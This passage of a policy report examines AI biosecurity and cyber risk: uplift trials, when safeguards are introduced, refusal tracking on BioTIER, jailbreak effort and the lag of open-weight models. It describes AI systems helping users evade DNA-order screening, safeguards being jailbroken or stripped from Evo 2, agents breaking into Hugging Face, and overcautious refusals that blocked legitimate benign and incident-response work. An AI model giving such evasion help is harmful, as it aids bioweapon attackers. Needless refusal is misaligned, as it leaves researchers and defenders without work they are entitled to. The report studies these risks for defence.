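| 25% | 49 |
| 15% | about 140 |
| 10% | about 435 |

A trial the size of the first one could therefore detect a fivefold uplift, but would probably miss a rise from 5% to 10%. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a finding of fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

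A trial with two groups of 435 would need 870 people. The original trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, so at the same rate the larger one would cost about $10.8 million. That estimate is probably too high, because METR describes most of the costs as fixed. Time may be the bigger problem, because a laboratory that can take 153 people at once would need six rounds of eight weeks, or most of a year, and by then companies would have replaced the models again.

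Showing that uplift had changed since 2025 would be harder still. The first trial measured the difference between its groups with a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, and no later trial can reduce that error. If uplift had changed by about 11 points, even a perfectly precise repeat would have only an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Researchers could learn more from smaller studies by also comparing intermediate steps, where success is more common. Detecting the difference seen in cell culture would take about 200 people per group. But someone who can grow cells may still be far from producing a virus.

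METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, each with several models, to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. Staffing is a bigger obstacle than money, since the first trial took four people more than a year. The proposal assumes that developers can tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release, which they can't do for an open-weight model.

Repeating the novice trial would still leave out people who already know some biology. They may gain more from a model than novices do because they can ask better questions and spot some of its mistakes. The Hindustan Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, PhD-level experts using its models worked faster and wrote better virology protocols than experts who had only the internet, but every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail. METR calls for pilot studies of expert uplift now, although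 experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

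## When safeguards are introduced and how they change after release

A laboratory trial takes longer than the gap between two releases, so developers have to decide on safeguards before they know how much a model would help someone cause harm. They could add stronger safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold or, more cautiously, as soon as tests can no longer rule out that it has.

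The policies that METR compared in December 2025 differ in when they require safeguards. Amazon's policy calls for them "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time let the company keep its ordinary protections only while it was confident that a model was well below the threshold, so an unclear result was a reason to strengthen them. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to act earlier still, when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

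### The cost of each mistake

If a developer introduces safeguards too late, users can get dangerous help in the meantime, and nobody can take it back. Safeguards introduced too early block legitimate research, and although the developer can loosen a filter later, researchers will still have lost time. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind points out that the information people use to create a bioweapon also helps them create a vaccine.

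A simple calculation shows how much evidence a developer should require. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the legitimate work they would block. Safeguards are worth adding when

p × L > C

If the harm (L) is 20 times the cost of the blocked work (C), the developer should introduce safeguards once p exceeds 5%. Waiting until p reaches 95% makes sense only if C is almost as large as L. Nobody can measure either quantity well, but for a weapon that could start a pandemic, L is probably so much larger than C that it is better to introduce safeguards while p is still low. The case for doing so is weaker when the possible harm is smaller or the safeguards are easy to defeat. If safeguards prevent only half as much harm, p must be twice as high to justify the same cost.

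Developers can also limit how much safeguards restrict legitimate users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give vetted users access to advanced capabilities. When users send biology or chemistry requests to Anthropic's Fable model, most are routed to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so many users still get an answer.

Conclusive evidence is harder to get in biology than in cyber security. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't have someone build a real bioweapon as a test, according to Steph Guerra of RAND. A developer that waited for conclusive evidence in biology might get it only after an attack.

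### The threshold decisions of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic followed the cautious rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections. Its evidence on biology came mainly from question sets and small trials.

The decision seems to have greatly changed what users could obtain. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) measured how often 52 models refused hazardous biology prompts. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute this difference to the Level 3 protections, but they ran their tests in 2026, so some of it could come from changes Anthropic made after release.

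OpenAI had several warnings before it decided in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT Agent, which carries out multi-step tasks for users, as "High" in biology and chemistry. It had already described its deep research product, with safeguards off, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. By spring 2025, its o3 model was outscoring expert virologists. That June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach the High threshold, according to Fortune (2025). Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted because its model might help a novice cause severe biological harm (Semafor, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk*, 2025).

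In cyber security, OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and it described this as a precaution too. It had stronger evidence when it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and on 18 August *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold.

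GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests, which is consistent with OpenAI's decision. More public evidence came in December, after OpenAI had acted, when AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra had also solved its Zero Energy range.

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), by mid-August OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

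OpenAI raised its rating of its models' cyber security capabilities from High to Critical in about seven months. In biology, it still rated its newest flagship model High in November 2026, 16 months after giving ChatGPT Agent the same rating. Faster progress in cyber security may explain part of the difference, but the Critical threshold is also harder to test in biology, because a full test would be unsafe. A model meets that threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or new biological agent without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

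### Hazardous answers after the biology decision

A High designation commits OpenAI to safeguards, but they can still fail. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received detailed answers. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the investigation for Gizmodo. The newspaper's sources said that biology and terrorism experts had reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons.

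OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. US law generally doesn't require it to, and the company says it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Users had sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also summarises the Journal's claims that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals might block health researchers. If that is accurate, they considered the same trade-off as in the calculation above and gave more weight to blocked research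 than Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

Many of these claims rest on unnamed sources, and the summaries differ. Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder describes them as continuing since then. Of the three, only Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* says that OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests. Any downgrade was temporary or limited, since OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in biology in 2026.

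Unlike a benchmark, the investigation provides evidence that safeguards failed with real users. But the summaries don't give the number of accurate answers, so they can't establish a failure rate, and they give no comparable figures for older models. It is therefore unclear whether the 2025 upgrade made hazardous help easier to obtain or whether OpenAI was better at noticing the requests.

### A lost safeguard in GPT-6.2 Astra

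A safeguard can also weaken between releases without any visible change to the public product. This almost happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, as SecureBio found when it tested requests for help evading DNA-order screening.

SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and, before delivering preliminary findings on 30 October, found that an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests with the outer biological classifiers off. Earlier pre-release models had refused 100%. The corrected version, probably among the launch candidates SecureBio received on 6 November, again refused 100%. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

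With the classifiers on, every version refused every request throughout the assessment. A tester with access only to the public configuration would have recorded 100% refusal each time and missed the problem.

The model's own refusals matter because an attacker may get past the classifiers, or the developer may switch them off for a trusted user. Suppose the classifiers miss one hazardous request in 100. If the model refuses 99% of the requests that get through, one request in 10,000 succeeds, compared with about one in 102 if it refuses 2.1%. In practice the second safeguard would help less, because a disguised request that gets past the classifiers may get past the model too.

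In some cases, the early version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio accepted that this could reduce the direct risk, but warned that the user might apply the same help to a dangerous sequence. A test that checked only whether the final sequence was dangerous could have counted such a reply as safe.

OpenAI corrected the problem within two weeks of the preliminary findings, which is a good reason to let outside testers switch off one safeguard at a time. However, SecureBio measured the improvement on the same test that had revealed the weakness, so the model might not refuse similar requests outside that test.

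### What repeated BioTIER runs have found

Safeguards also change after release, by which time most published test results are out of date. SecureBio tracks these changes with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand. Of these, 398 are requests for hazardous or dual-use information that a model should not give to the general public. The other 144 concern benign biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects, and a model should answer them.

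In BioTIER, three other models classify each reply by majority vote. A reply counts as an answer if it contains the substance of what the user asked for, even if it includes warnings. This avoids a weakness of FUSE, which could count a reply as a refusal because of its opening words. BioTIER also records whether the developer's interface blocked the reply, so researchers can often distinguish a filter from a refusal by the model.

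Marshall and colleagues first tested four leading models in spring 2026 and repeated the test on 2 July. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes what the organisation found when it began regular runs in October.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | little change |
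| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | little change |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | little change |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | little change |
| Grok 4.7 | early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | slight rise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | about 99% throughout | 37.3% → 56.7% |

The large changes between May and July are unlikely to be due to chance. Marshall and colleagues gave each model each prompt ten times, which should keep random variation between two runs to about one percentage point.

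Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals probably rose because of the filter that Google added outside the model. In May, all of the refusals were written replies, while in July almost all were blocks by the interface. The share of benign prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the extra protection had little effect on legitimate users in this test.

Refusals fell for both Grok models. For Grok 4.7, SecureBio traced the fall to fewer blocks by the interface, which suggests that xAI loosened a filter. Users could therefore get more help with hazardous requests from the same model than a month earlier, although its knowledge probably hadn't changed.

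A developer can partly reverse a model's excessive caution, as happened with Claude Opus 5.5. In one week, the number of benign prompts it answered rose from about 54 to about 82 of the 144, while it still refused almost every hazardous one. Anthropic said in November that it had been reducing false alarms in its classifiers.

Even after that change, Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer benign prompts than any of the 52 models in the original study, where the lowest score was 76.3%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This result probably overstates the effect on ordinary biology questions, because ten of the 24 benign themes are close to dangerous subjects, and the earlier Claude models made most of their unnecessary refusals on those themes. However, biosecurity researchers and virologists are likely to ask about those same themes.

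A developer's risk designation is a poor guide to how often its model refuses. In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had special protections for biology, yet their refusal rates differed by almost 28 percentage points. GPT-5.5 refused less often in July than in May, although OpenAI had classified it as High.

A high average can also hide a serious gap. Marshall and colleagues left one theme in the highest-risk category unnamed for safety. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme, and it accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models answered.

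An attacker can also switch models. In BioTIER, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and with five other models included, at least one of the six answered 388. Strict refusals therefore protect mainly against misuse of abilities that more permissive models lack. BioTIER doesn't measure whether answers are accurate, so some of DeepSeek-V3.1's 379 answers may not be useful.

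### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

BioTIER uses single, direct requests, whereas a determined attacker would try to get around a refusal. AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request. AISI found one for every system it had tested by late 2025, and the answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

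AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one system, using an already public weakness. Defeating the other system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

These results are strong evidence that safeguards can improve, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. Both results concern biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse. AISI found less progress in other areas and for some other developers' models.

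Seven hours is also little time for a skilled group that intends to cause mass harm. Once someone publishes an attack, the next person may need only minutes, as happened with the weaker system. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can fix the weakness, so how quickly it does so matters as much as the effort needed for the first attack.

Safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

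### How often developers must repeat their tests

Most policies tie new tests to a new model or a gain in capability, and only some set a calendar interval. The table lists the main terms from METR's December 2025 comparison. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and in August OpenAI was preparing a new version of its policy, so their current terms may differ.

| Policy or law | When the developer must test or report again |
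|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or after six months of improvements in elicitation |
| OpenAI | For every new frontier model it plans to release, and after significant changes to a model's deployment; no fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind | At first release, and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities |
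| Microsoft | Initial assessment at least every six months |
| Naver | Every three months as a goal, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance |
| Amazon | During training, before release, and before major updates that could increase capability |
| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment before release; updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Published summary of risk assessments with each new or substantially modified frontier model |

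California's law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The law sets no fixed interval for reporting on a released model that hasn't changed. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

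Six months is a long interval for cyber security, because at AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in that time. Safeguards can change even faster, as Claude Opus 5.5's handling of benign prompts did within a week.

If a rule requires new tests only when capability rises, a weakened filter can also go untested. OpenAI's policy could cover a weakened filter as a significant change in deployment, and the European code requires an updated report if a change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. In both cases, someone first has to notice the change. The European code requires developers to monitor models continuously after release, but a more specific rule could require them to rerun a fixed set of hazardous and benign prompts every week and whenever they alter a filter.

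## The time between a new capability and uncontrolled access to it

Retesting a filter helps only while the developer controls access to the model. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, people can use that capability without a filter. Defenders therefore have limited time to act, and whether it is enough depends on the capability and the protective measure.

The window for a single capability opens when testers demonstrate the capability or when someone can reliably forecast it, whichever comes first. It closes when people can use the capability without enforceable safeguards. Releasing a hosted model doesn't close the window, because the developer still controls access. Theft of the parameters closes it for the thief, and an open-weight release closes it for everyone who can run the model.

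A protective measure is in time if

s + d ≤ c

where s is the date on which work starts, d is the time needed to deploy the measure, and c is the date on which the window closes. If nobody starts before the window opens, a measure that takes longer than the whole window can't be in time. (Whether hazardous knowledge that builds up over many releases changes these dates is a separate question.)

### A worked example

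Suppose a developer releases a closed model with a new dangerous capability at month 0. Nobody forecast the capability, testers detect it at month 1, and an open-weight model matches it at month 4, so the window between detection and uncontrolled access lasts three months.

| Measure | Work starts | Work ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the closed model (2 months) | Month 1 | Month 3 | One month to spare |
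| National DNA-order screening programme (18 months) | Month 1 | Month 19 | 15 months late |
| The same programme, begun on a forecast | Month −14 | Month 4 | Just in time |

To be ready in time, the screening programme must start 14 months before the closed model exists. If it starts only after a test result, it will be late. It could still prevent harm from month 19 onwards, but people would have the capability without that protection for 15 months.

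The classifier is ready in time but soon loses much of its value, because from month 4 an attacker can switch to the open-weight model. Screening works whichever model the attacker used, because it checks the DNA order itself.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of window an adaptation buffer, a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model parameters and building safeguards into models.

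Toner objects that such a policy can't work for long because it targets a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, and an attacker needs only a model that meets it. Governments can realistically monitor a frontier target, meaning the most capable models at a given moment, because training those models takes huge computing clusters that few organisations own.

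Toner illustrates where indefinite control would lead by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon keeps shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Better forecasts and uplift trials can make it start earlier, and developers can make it end later by keeping new frontier models private for a while. Governments and companies would use the time to screen DNA orders, prepare to produce vaccines quickly, and help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. She presents these measures as a sketch and accepts that the buffer may be too short.

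Toner's plan depends heavily on the forecast. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of doing so. The laboratory trial in summer 2025 then found no significant effect on whether novices completed the core tasks. This shows how hard it can be to tell when a buffer has begun, though it doesn't refute a forecast about later models. Starting DNA screening too early seems better than starting it too late, because screening also works against attackers who don't use AI.

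### Why old capabilities get cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a capability spreads after a large developer reaches it. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training. The function f_h converts this money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts those operations into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods.

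For AI chips, the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better methods halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. The paper also reports that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which fits this combined rate.

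If the same rates applied to a language model that costs $100 million to train, an equally good one would cost about $8 million two years later. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more organisations can then afford the same level of performance. A developer that still spent $100 million would get a model that would have cost about $1.3 billion two years earlier. This is the performance effect, and it usually keeps the largest developers ahead. They therefore tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, and Pilz and colleagues call the time before others follow a critical period for preparing defences.

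During that period, the leaders can use their stronger models for defence, such as finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model doesn't help enough. The leaders' advantage also shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling.

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can use the model without paying to train it. A single company's decision can therefore end the period of controlled access long before falling training costs would have.

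### Capabilities found after release

Sometimes the time to prepare safeguards runs out before anyone knows a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer tests an open-weight model, finds no dangerous capability and releases it at month 0. At month 9, someone discovers that new tools let the model carry out attacks it failed at in the original tests. Unless someone had forecast this earlier, any safeguards begun in response would be too late, because the model had already been publicly available for nine months.

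AISI's comparison of software-engineering scaffolds showed that better tools have greatly improved models after release. Toner writes that her plan could fail if new techniques suddenly make already available models much better at hacking. In the gpt-oss retraining study, researchers looked for such hidden ability before release, but only with the methods of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai can't recall the model, but browser developers can reduce the danger by delivering updates sooner after a fix becomes public.

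The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped write, argues that developers of open-weight models should act on weaker signs of danger than developers of hosted models. A hosted model's later safeguards can reduce some of the risk that testers missed, while an open-weight developer can't even ensure that users install a corrected version. The framework also describes large benefits of open release, including for security research, so acting on weaker signs has a real downside.

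### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. An open-weight model can have a short lag and still perform well below the best closed model. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. For a fixed capability, the lag matters more, but the nine-point gap matters to a defender who hopes to stay ahead by using the best model.

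Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on its general Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. It then averages these lags. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, instead compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models that performed similarly on cyber tests.

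| Source | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Outside data on general performance, cited in December 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber tests of open-weight models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
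| Epoch AI | Cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI found that open-weight models' lag in general capabilities grew slightly, while AISI found that their lag in cyber capabilities shrank. Both findings can be right, because open-weight models may catch up in one field and fall behind in another. The starting periods also differ, since Epoch AI's first average covers almost three years and AISI's earlier range covers nine months of releases.

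Neither change is certain. Epoch AI's estimate rose by one month, but changing its matching rule would shift the estimate by more than that. If the open-weight model had to score higher, rather than just not significantly lower, the 2026 lag would be six months.

AISI's 2026 range is based on only two models. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. On the main network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when new. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on that network was therefore longer than the headline range.

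The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because the lag drops on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows until the next one arrives. AISI measured from release dates, when the lag is lowest, whereas Epoch AI's average includes the days between releases.

GLM-5.2 had also caught up only with models from before the large jump in cyber ability in April 2026. AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match that jump. Later evidence suggests they were slow to match it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months is also consistent with a lag that has stopped shrinking, although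 it comes from different tests.

Public benchmarks may make the lag of open-weight models look too short. The forum post *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more closely to public tests. Private benchmarks may overstate the lag, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may worsen the models' performance.

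An average lag can also be much shorter than the window for a particular capability. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. The first open-weight model to score higher was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 on 20 April 2026, more than eight months later. No closed model had passed 151.6 until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so Epoch AI's method puts Kimi K2.6 about five months behind, even under the strict rule, although someone preparing for what GPT-5 could do had more than eight months. The scores are uncertain by several points, so an open-weight model may have caught up sooner. Open models took over a year to match GPT-4 on the coding benchmark used in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

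None of these estimates is specific to biology, and AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities. The closest comparison for biology is in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), which reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a biology troubleshooting test. Converting that gap into months would require a series of older results. OpenAI also made both models and chose when to release them, so the comparison reveals little about how quickly rivals catch up. Researchers could get a better estimate by applying Epoch AI's day-by-day method to SecureBio's biology index.

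The disagreement over the lag hardly matters for slow measures. In the worked example, the 18-month screening programme would still be nine months late if the lag were ten months instead of four. The disagreement matters more for measures of intermediate length. A measure that takes six months and starts at month 1 would be three months late with a four-month lag and just in time with a seven-month lag.

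### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Release dates don't show when a particular attacker or defender can use a capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model that separates the release date from the time attackers need to find an adequate substitute and the time defenders need to deploy protection. Skilled attackers may steal a model, train a copy on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A hospital or a volunteer software maintainer often has none of these options, so withholding a model can delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to delay.

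In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt). With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one after a year. If the language model is equally useful to both, an immediate open release therefore adds more to defenders' capabilities than to attackers' by that date.

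The case for releasing a model depends partly on casual attackers, who gain nearly the full benefit of a hazardous capability because they have almost no other way to get it. Safeguards can deter many of them, even if a skilled attacker could remove those safeguards from an open-weight model.

One compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and release it publicly after τ years. This provides a real head start only if the defenders deploy protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, the probability is

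P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would finish before the attackers if there were no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release. The table shows the formula's results for rates that Commey uses as illustrations.

| Defenders' average deployment time | Attackers' average time to a substitute | 4 months' head start | 12 months' head start | No public release |
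|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 50% | 70% | 72% |
| 24 months | 13 months | 13% | 26% | 34% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 9% | 11% | 11% |

When defenders are slow and attackers are fast, giving defenders a year of exclusive access succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it adds almost nothing. Helping defenders deploy faster would help much more. When attackers are slower, a longer head start is worthwhile.

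The formula overstates the chance that measures that can't be rushed will finish early. Because it assumes a constant rate, a programme that takes 18 months on average has a 20% chance of finishing within four months, even before attackers are considered. A real screening programme with fixed legal and technical steps has no chance of finishing that soon.

The inputs are also assumptions, and Commey keeps them separate from the evidence on actual releases. The paper compares controlled access, a head start for defenders, open release with safeguards, and open release with almost no safeguards, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. Controlled access is best in 8% of cases when the inputs vary over narrow ranges and in 32% when they vary over wide ones. Because these percentages depend on the ranges chosen, they can't be read as the odds that a policy is right.

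Some evidence suggests that restrictions can slow defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's response team asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but they refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team completed the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey notes that nobody measured how often such refusals happen or how much time they cost, so this case can't supply a value for the model.

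Even an open-weight release doesn't give everyone access at once. Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after it began offering the model as a hosted service, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. The time available to put a measure in place against lone attackers with ordinary computers may therefore be several months longer than the open-weight lag. A state may steal a model or build its own before any open-weight release, so the time available for a measure against states may be shorter than that lag.

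## Does accumulating hazardous knowledge move the window for intervention?

If each release adds to the hazardous knowledge in circulation, developers and governments may have to act sooner than they otherwise would. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each generation of models makes more hazardous knowledge accessible.
2. Nobody can recall the parameters of an open-weight model.
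3. Lack of knowledge is a main barrier for attackers.
4. Some protective measures work only before access spreads.
5. Effective intervention must therefore come earlier.

### Two meanings of accumulation

"Accumulating" could mean that the best model available to attackers keeps improving. In that case, older releases add nothing, and neither does a new open-weight model that is no better than the last. It could also mean that attackers benefit from a growing stock of tools, published guides, datasets and trained people, even while the best model stays the same. Copies of a model are part of this stock. They keep the model available if its developer or a hosting company withdraws it, but they don't make an attack easier.

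Let M(t) be the help that the best accessible model gives an attacker at time t, and K(t) the extra help from everything else in circulation. The attacker's total help is M(t) if only the best model matters, and roughly M(t) + K(t) if the rest matters too.

Suppose an attack requires 70 points of help. The best open-weight model provides 60 in January, and the next one, due in December, will provide 72. If only the model matters, the window for intervention closes in December. If accumulating hazardous knowledge adds two points a month, the window closes in June, six months before the new release.

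Researchers could test whether accumulated knowledge matters, or only the model, by giving the same old model to similar groups of people in 2026 and 2028, each with the tools and guides available at the time. If accumulated knowledge matters, the later group should do better, or finish faster and at lower cost. Otherwise, both groups should do equally well.

In cyber security, better tools and instructions alone raised one model's success rate in AISI's tests, which is evidence that the stock matters. The evidence in biology is weaker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The stock is growing, but a count of tools doesn't show whether they make an attack easier.

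*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, offers a more direct comparison. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences, had left certain viruses out of its training data as a safeguard. Black, an expert, needed several weeks to partly undo that safeguard. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, later used the coding agent Claude Code to do something similar in a weekend for about $760.

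Lukosiute had a capable agent, but she also had research code that nobody had published when Black made his attempt, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better model from that of more published research. The improvement was also modest, and on sequences the model had not trained on, it was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Other public models already did better on some of the relevant tasks, so if only the best model matters, the experiment added nothing to the risk.

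### What each release adds

A new release doesn't always give users more help with hazardous requests, because its safeguards may be stricter. But a user who is refused can switch to an open-weight model, and DeepSeek's open-weight models have improved on the hazard-specific questions in FUSE.

The first premise is therefore easier to defend as a claim about the best model available without enforceable safeguards. The capability of the best such model can't fall while people keep copies of it.

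Those copies are almost certainly permanent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that publishing the parameters of a model that could help create weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower. Terrorists could then use the model, and they are much more likely than a state to make a bioweapon.

However, a model that stays available permanently doesn't necessarily stay dangerous. Once developers fix a software flaw and users install the fix, an old model's ability to exploit it is much less useful. Biology offers fewer quick fixes, so permanent availability matters more there. It also matters most the first time an ability becomes public, because if an open-weight model can already help with a task, withholding a second model that is no better at it achieves little.

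### What attackers lack

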